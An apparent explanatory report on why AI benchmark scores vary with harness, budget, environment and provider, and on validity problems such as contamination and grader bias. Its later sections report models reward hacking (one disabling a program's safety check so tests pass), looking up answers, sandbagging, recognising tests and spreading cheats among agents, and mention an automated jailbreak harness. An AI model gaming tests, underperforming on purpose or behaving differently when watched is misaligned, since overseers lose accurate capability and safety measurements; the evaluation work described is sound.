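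OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found an even larger effect with the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on non-public games for the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
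|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The often-quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in their columns. At the same effort setting, the adapter adds between 35.9 points (max) and 80.5 points (low). Changing the effort setting shifts the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but only 3 with the adapter, where every score is close to the ceiling. This is probably because a model needs far more reasoning when it must reconstruct the game every turn. The effect of the harness can't be given as a single number because it depends on the rest of the setup.

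The choice of harness still affects the scores of later models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Readers who overlook the harness will misjudge how fast models are improving. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra was tested with the adapter and Sol with the standard harness. When both used the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher, which is still a very large advance. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came with the change of harness.

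### The budget

An agent with a larger token budget can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute measured this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If that is a relative gain, an agent that had completed 10 steps of an attack would complete about 16. OpenAI also reports that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the institute's result at that budget is a lower bound on what the models can do. A reader assessing whether such a model is dangerous can't conclude from this result that it would fail with a billion tokens.

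OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success when someone could repeat the attempt. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is c/p. For example, if an attack succeeds 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, the expected cost of a success is $2,500. An attacker who spends $5,000 on 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Many attackers could afford this, so reporting only the 2% success rate can make the attack look harmless.

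The calculation requires the success rate on one particular task. An average of 2% over 50 tasks could mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 49, in which case extra attempts would not help. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, which is usually easy in hacking but much harder in drug design.

Testers can set a budget in tokens, attempts, time or money, and fixing one of these does not fix the others. Astra's run on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness cost almost twice as much with no reasoning as it did at maximum effort, presumably because the model wasted more moves. A dollar also buys about 13 times as many input tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash as for Astra. A comparison with equal token budgets could therefore have a different winner from one with equal spending, and a buyer will usually care more about the second.

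### The execution environment

In a coding test, the agent installs software, writes programs and runs them inside a container, an isolated workspace with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded the resources that the benchmark recommends for the task, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed them briefly. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

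Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score did not change significantly because the agent would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. In total, the score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

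With plenty of memory, the agent could also use methods that had been impossible before, so fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. In one task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, while a loose one favours agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools. Either may be worth testing, but the two scores do not measure quite the same ability.

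The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this.

Anthropic advises benchmark developers to specify two levels of computing resources for each task, a guaranteed allowance and a higher limit at which the system shuts the container down, and to set them so that the score is about the same at both. It advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points in agentic tests unless the setups are documented and match. The 3-point rule is a rough guide because it is based largely on one benchmark and on Anthropic's own models. A test that involves large software builds may need a wider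 margin.

Sometimes the environment fails completely for certain tasks. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved, and a rival's score on the full set might fall inside that range.

Scores also depend on what the agent can reach from the container. Agents had been looking up finished fixes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, sealed off the projects' histories and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

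### The provider that serves the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, other companies can run the same model and sell access to it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found that every model's score varied by provider. The gap was widest for GLM-4.6. The Decoder reports that it scored around 80% with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst.

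Most of this gap probably comes from missing answers rather than worse ones. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, while others returned empty or incomplete responses or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time and the provider loses half its answers, the score is 40%. On its public leaderboard, Epoch AI normally reports a score only once no errors remain. That rule is better for measuring the model, but a buyer who would depend on the provider has good reason to count a lost answer as a failure.

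Other faults are harder to notice because every request still returns an answer. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers, Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting. The model therefore performed the same at all three settings. A tester who looked only at those scores might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help.

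Providers also served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Such launch bugs usually disappear over time, but most people look for independent scores in the first days after a release, when those scores are least reliable.

Even a single company may offer its model through more than one interface. Testers like the older Chat Completions format because nearly every provider supports it. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface instead, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Testers can guard against such differences by using the developer's own service, but Epoch AI notes that these services often offer weaker data protection than other providers. A tester with confidential questions may therefore choose another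 provider, after checking that they can reproduce a known score there.

### A shared harness or a tailored one

A tester who runs two models in the same harness, with the same budget and environment, can attribute a clear difference in their scores to the models, but the harness may suit one model better. For example, OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes that reasoning removes something they have learned to rely on. A model that habitually writes fuller notes would be less affected.

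Evaluators can instead give each model the harness that suits it best. This shows more of what each model can do, but the score also reflects the skill and effort of the engineers who built the harness. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune a customised harness to the benchmark. It recommends using a simple shared harness to compare models, and using the leading commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do.

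The choice of harness can decide whether one model appears to lead. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5 by 62.7% to 30.2%. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, which is level with Astra's 99.9%. The toolkit's developers ran that test themselves, perhaps on different games, so the tie is uncertain. If it holds, the two models may be equally good at these games once they have a decent memory, or the games may be too easy to separate strong models that have a good harness. To find out which, both models would have to be tested in both harnesses on harder games.

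ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface and decide for itself what to write down. That is reasonable to test, but the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move faces a harder task than they did.

When OpenAI published its July results, François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepted general interface settings but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, The Decoder reports. He also acknowledged "a potential parity issue". Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, the shared harness was less neutral than it appeared.

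Chollet's distinction is also useful for other benchmarks. A memory feature that every customer gets on every task is part of the product, while results from code written for one set of games mostly reflect what its programmers knew about those games. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that falls between these cases. The harness, called PRO-LONG, let the model write and run programs, and the model wrote its own maze solver for a maze game. ARC Prize still treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such help. It now labels standard and Provider Adapter results clearly and publishes them separately.

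### Matching the setup to the claim

For each of its three kinds of claim, OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 sets out how to run the test and what to report.

| Claim | Setup | What the tester should report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, budget, cost, and why this setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
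| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | All of these, plus the cost for each system and the known limitations |
| The safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack from the type of attacker in question | The safeguards in place, the attack strategy, the harness and the attacker's budget |

The point about harnesses also applies to attacks, as the row on safeguards shows. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts built a custom harness to automate their attack. The harness inserted the attack pattern into the conversation, kept it there across turns and after blocked requests, and applied it to each forbidden question. A test with simple prompts might not have revealed how well the pattern worked when automated. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can make a problem look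 more likely or more severe than it is, so the tester has to decide which attacker to imitate.

Under this scheme, ARC Prize's two figures for Astra don't contradict each other, because the 99.9% supports a claim about what Astra can do and the 62.7% supports a comparison. The scheme's weak point is the word "credible", because no one can show that a better harness doesn't exist. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore always depends on how hard somebody tried. OpenAI accepts part of this and asks testers to call a result a lower bound if performance is still rising when they stop.

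OpenAI wrote the playbook for outside testers, but its own launch table for Astra, published four months later, would not satisfy it because the table reports maximum scores and omits budgets. Under the playbook's rules, a table should also disclose when it compares systems in different optimised setups.

The playbook also asks outside testers to use Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, as a "common floor" for OpenAI models. Testers may use any harness, but they should at least run a baseline in Codex, the tool that users are likely to have. This is a sensible minimum for claims about what a model can do, because Codex uses compaction and keeps the model's reasoning, which would prevent the kind of underestimate that OpenAI found on ARC-AGI-3. The command-line version is open source, so other testers can inspect and rerun the same setup.

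Testing a model with a plain coding agent such as Codex is only a minimum. The UK institute's experts used Codex to build their attack harness, so a test that used only plain Codex would have missed their strongest attack. A coding agent also doesn't suit every test. On ARC-AGI-3, it would let the model write programs to solve the games, which neither the standard harness nor the human baseline allows.

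The case for using Codex as a shared harness is weakest when comparing models from different companies. OpenAI suggests the command-line version as an example for coding tests, but notes in its July article that commercial developers optimise harnesses for their own models' features and quirks. A rival's model would then be tested in a harness that OpenAI had tuned for its own, and the playbook gives no figures on how other companies' models perform in it. Testing each model in its own company's product allows a fair comparison of the products, but doesn't isolate the models' contribution to the scores.

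Testers can check whether a ranking depends on the harness by using a fixed set of harnesses, which is one of the playbook's options. A tester could run every model in Codex, Claude Code and a simple independent harness such as mini-SWE-agent, and publish all the scores. Suppose OpenAI's model beats Anthropic's by 72% to 64% in Codex but loses by 66% to 73% in Claude Code. Each model does better than its rival in its own developer's harness, so the ranking depends on the harness. If one model won in all three, a reader could be much more confident that it was the better model. Running three harnesses costs about three times as much as running one, and the tester must record the exact version of each, since an update to Codex or Claude Code could change the scores even if the models stayed the same.

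## When a score does not measure what it is taken to measure

Two laboratories can use the same harness, budget and environment, get the same score, and both be wrong about what the model can do. The test items may be faulty, the model may have seen the answers, or it may have found a way to pass without doing the task.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI testers did, because personality traits can't be measured directly. They use "construct" for what a test is meant to measure, and "construct validity" for how well a score provides evidence about it. Mathematical reasoning is a construct that testers can only measure indirectly, by setting problems and counting correct answers. That count also depends on how well the model reads the question, does arithmetic and follows the answer format.

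One check is to compare scores from several tests. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the latent factor model, the simplest mathematical version of this idea. In its standard form, a model's score on test j is λⱼF + eⱼ, where F is the hidden ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eⱼ is everything specific to that test. If all the scores are on a common scale and the e terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. Two mathematics tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Discriminant validity is harder to establish for language models because stronger models tend to do better at everything,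 so a mathematics test will also correlate with a translation test.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark developers handle such questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then accepted 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

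About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. About 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because when the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything published after 2024.

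Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers:

1. Define the ability, and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by checking separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a good score doesn't predict how a model will cope with large ones.
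4. If the items come from an older benchmark or exam, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Explain why these tasks and this scoring rule support the intended claim.

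The team applied its list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and found the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics. Its developers had noticed that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning, so they gave their model a calculator, but they did no error analysis. Later models also did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. GSM8K gives weaker support to claims about general logical reasoning.

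### Broken items

A broken item has a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, missing files or an unfair scoring rule. Most of these faults lower scores because they reject good answers, but a test that is too lenient raises scores.

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard these faults are to remove. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and its repair must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and discarding the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published a new audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

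| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description does not ask for | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description covers one |
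| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks the auditors examined, all of which a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and small differences between leading models near that ceiling are weak evidence of differences in programming skill. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, which is where overly lenient tests would be, since models pass them.

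### Contamination

Contamination raises scores by giving a model access to a test's answers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST (renamed CAISSI in 2026), distinguishes answers that were in the model's training data from answers that the model finds during the test. Cutting off internet access prevents only the second kind.

OpenAI first suspected training contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. When a flawed task rejects valid solutions, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage unrelated to skill.

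To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task, trying to draw out details they should not have had access to. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three had been exposed to some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised each model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

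Testers can more easily measure the effect of answers that a model finds during the test, because they can block access and run the test again. Scale AI, another testing organisation, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%, NIST reports. The loss was similar for Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor's experiment on SWE-bench Pro. CAISI found much less of this in its own records from 2025, where only o3 had used a newer version of the code to solve any of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it had done so twice. The error evidently varies a lot with the model and the test, so testers can't correct for it with a standard deduction.

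### Errors and bias in language-model graders

Bean and colleagues found that 17% of benchmarks used a language model to grade at least some answers. Such graders can score free text, but they can also give higher scores for features that have little to do with quality, commonly length.

HealthBench, a test of medical advice, awards points for each criterion an answer meets. A longer answer has more chances to meet them, even if a patient would find it less useful. OpenAI estimated the effect of length by running several models at different levels of wordiness. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

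GPT-5.1 originally scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. The length adjustment deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so it loses 13.3 points. GPT-5's averaged 2,904, so it loses 5.4. The adjusted scores are 50.9 and 57.7, which turns GPT-5.1's lead of about 1 point into a deficit of almost 7. The adjustment is probably too harsh on some answers, since extra length sometimes adds useful information. OpenAI publishes both scores and the average length, so readers can judge for themselves.

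Automatic scoring can also produce scores that are too low. In the same document, GPT-5.5 scores 0.868 on avoiding hateful content, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports in a footnote that it traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. A reader who missed the footnote would conclude that the newer model was less safe. Testers can find such errors by having people grade a sample of the same answers, especially where a score has changed unexpectedly.

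### Reward hacking

A grader usually checks something that is easier to observe than the ability the evaluation is meant to measure. On SWE-bench Verified, it checks whether the code passes certain tests, and models sometimes pass them without fixing the bug. CAISI found that o4-mini did this in 5 of 498 tasks. In one of them, the bug was triggering a safety check in the program, and the model disabled the check.

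A few successes achieved by reward hacking can change a result greatly. METR, an independent organisation that tests leading models, estimates their time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent should complete with a given probability, usually 50%. GPT-5.4's horizon was first estimated at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The suite has relatively few very long tasks, so each result on one of them strongly affects the estimate.

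The problem was so severe with GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published three estimates and considered none of them a robust measurement.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

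Counting a cheating attempt as a failure tends to understate ability, because the model could sometimes have done the task honestly. Understating ability is the more dangerous error when evaluators are judging whether a model poses a risk. Discarding the attempts can overstate ability, because if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the tasks that remain are the ones it finds easier. In this case, discarding also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

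Testers look for reward hacking in the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model search transcripts of hacking tests. Every model had tried to cheat in some of them. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This rate includes failed attempts, and CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes.

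Asking a model about its own cheating is an unreliable check. The models AISI tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes any capability result. It treats the rates from its automatic search as lower bounds, since the search may miss some cases.

### Refusals

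Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test of dangerous abilities consists largely of such requests. Refusals earn no credit, so they lower the capability score. If a model could solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses one task in ten regardless of difficulty, it will score 63%. In a test of safeguards, the same refusals would raise its score.

Evaluators usually get around refusals by testing a special version of the model that refuses less. For their hacking tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI such a version, along with one representative of the public release. CAISI's experts used the release version and switched to the special one when the model refused. Testing this way shows what the model can do, but an ordinary user might not get the same help.

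Safeguards can also affect a score without a visible refusal, as when Claude Fable 5 passes a flagged request to an older model. OpenAI asks testers to report how many attempts were affected by refusals. Readers can use that count to bound the error in the score. If refusals affected 8 of 100 attempts and the model solved 60 of the others, it would have solved between 60 and 68 without refusals.

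### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

A model might also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. It would have a motive if it understood that a high score could lead its developer to remove an ability or withhold the model from release. Sandbagging makes a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged (*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*).

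Apollo tests for sandbagging by giving the model the same kind of questions with and without a reason to fail. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50%, the model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It also answered every question correctly on two other sandbagging tests. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

GPT-5.5's written reasoning makes the result harder to interpret. In 52% of the attempts where the model had a reason to fail, it showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). When it had no reason to fail, the figure was 0%. In some of its reasoning, the model called the exercise a sandbagging test. GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it realised it was being tested. Apollo's experiment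 can't show which explanation is right, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a larger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that detects a test can behave better in response, but detecting the test does not enable it to solve a hard chemistry problem. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 showed such strong awareness of being tested that Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

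Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo's overall figure for GPT-5.5 in April was 22.1%, so the model version or the mix of tests had presumably changed, and only figures from the same round are comparable. The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. METR has a similar concern about misbehaviour in general, and says that a future model that shows much less of it may have learned to avoid detection.

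### Different rules for suspect results

Testers who look for these problems and correct for them get more valid scores, but their corrections differ. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A solves 60 as intended, passes 10 by a shortcut and fails 30. Model B solves 64 as intended and fails 36.

| Treatment of the shortcuts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70.0% | 64.0% |
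| Discard them | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Count them as failures | 60.0% | 64.0% |

Model A leads under two of these rules and Model B under the third, although the same transcripts are scored each time. Testers differ on how to score cheating. METR normally counts it as failure. CAISI suggests that testers find and discard cheating attempts when they are rare, and have the scoring system mark them as failures when they are common.

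The testers also define cheating differently. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. AISI's covers actions outside the scope of the task or against its explicit rules. CAISI's covers any solution that defeats the purpose of the test, even if no rule forbade it and the model could not have known it was cheating. If an agent looks up a published fix when nobody has told it not to, it has clearly cheated by CAISI's definition, but under AISI's a reviewer would first have to decide whether the search was out of scope.

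Scores also depend on how cheating is detected, and a laboratory that searches harder for it will generally report lower scores for the same model. CAISI had three language models examine each transcript, and it reported the cases where their average confidence score was at least 5. People then checked the apparent successes. A lower threshold would have produced more cases to check and perhaps more exclusions.

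Testers also drop different items. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for the 484 tasks that work on its computers, whereas CAISI used 498. CAISI had also allowed internet access so that agents could install software. It learned that other testers had not allowed this only when it read the transcripts they had posted. It now runs coding tests offline.

Clearer instructions reduce cheating but can also change the test. CAISI's old prompt for one hacking benchmark forbade models to look up further details of a vulnerability. The new prompt lets them download the program's source code, as a human researcher would, but still forbids them to look up analyses or attack code. The new test is fairer, but its scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

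OpenAI recommends that testers state which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol nearly meet this recommendation. A reader can compare another laboratory's result with whichever estimate follows the same rule for handling disqualified successes.

### Agents that share an environment

The usual standard errors assume that one trial does not affect another. That is reasonable when each agent starts in a fresh container, but agents increasingly work in groups and can read one another's files and messages.

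In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

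The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On the second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a case outside these experiments. In a Google DeepMind study, knowledge of a scoring flaw spread through a group of 100 agents, and the group then received credit for every problem it had not yet solved.

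Running 256 agents in one environment does not give a tester 256 independent trials. By the formula for grouped items, if the correlation between agents' results is only 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 255 × 0.1 = 26.5 times what it would be for independent agents. The 256 results then contain about as much information as 10 independent ones. A tester who wants to measure a single agent should give each trial its own files and memory, and erase them afterwards.

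Testing agents in isolation gives the wrong answer, however, if customers will use them as a team. The 7% that Vaid measured for agents working alone would predict very poorly how they behave once the shared record contains an accepted cheat. To test a team, the evaluator has to run many separate teams and count each team as one trial. Twenty teams of 16 agents use 320 agents but provide only 20 independent results.

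## Comparing results from different laboratories and testers

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in one week of September 2026. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) doubted that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1, as someone might conclude from the published benchmarks alone. Marie complained that developers disclose very little about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling behind their scores. Even a developer that measures its own model carefully chooses which benchmarks to publish, which version of the model to test, and where to get its rivals' scores.

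### What goes into a launch table

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows. Thirteen have no score for any other company's model, and OpenAI built many of those 13 tests itself. Astra is first or tied for first in 22 of the other 27. Rivals win the remaining five, including Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable 5.1 leads by almost 8 points, and two composite indexes from Artificial Analysis, an outside firm that chose the mix of tests in each. A Claude model comes first in both indexes. The only Google model in the table is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which appears in eight rows and costs a small fraction of Astra's price.

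Anthropic also reports tests of its own. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one, CVE Rediscovery, in which a model must find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. These results are good evidence of progress within one company, but they don't help a buyer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

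When a table includes rivals' models, their scores can come from several sources. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. For BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it reported Claude scores that reflect three changes Anthropic had made to the test. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it used scores from the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. OpenAI discloses all this in footnotes, and each choice is defensible, but a reader cannot tell how much of Astra's 12-point lead on BenchCAD is due to Anthropic's changes.

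A developer can also choose favourable conditions for its own model. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code that was ready to merge, with no needless test files. OpenAI says the message resembles one in its Codex product and that nobody tuned it for the test. Astra still finished slightly behind a Claude model in both FrontierCode results.

The choice of test conditions also affects the scores of a company's older models. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, the table lists 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for Astra, a sevenfold improvement. According to a footnote, the benchmark's 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Compared with that score, Astra's is a little over three times as high.

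An error in one company's published scores can spread to another company's comparison table. Anthropic generally takes rivals' figures from their published results or from public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the tests itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test, so anyone who had copied them before then had copied wrong figures. OpenAI also cautions that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

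### Which model gave the answers

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Blocked requests to Fable 5.2 now go to one of two other models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, so a score labelled "Fable 5.2" can include responses from three models.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. In its launch table for the next version, which the software company Vellum reproduces, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero wherever its safeguards intervened on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Other benchmarks score these interventions differently.

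| Benchmark | Who reported the score | Treatment of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Anthropic | Fable 5 scores zero |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | Opus 5 answers for Fable 5.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | The benchmark's leaderboard | Nine of 122 tasks left out for Fable 5.2 |
| ExploitGym, ScreenSpot-Pro | OpenAI | Mythos scores printed in the Fable columns |
| GeneBench Pro, LifeSciBench, MedChemBench | OpenAI | No score for Fable 5 or 5.1, which refuse most questions |

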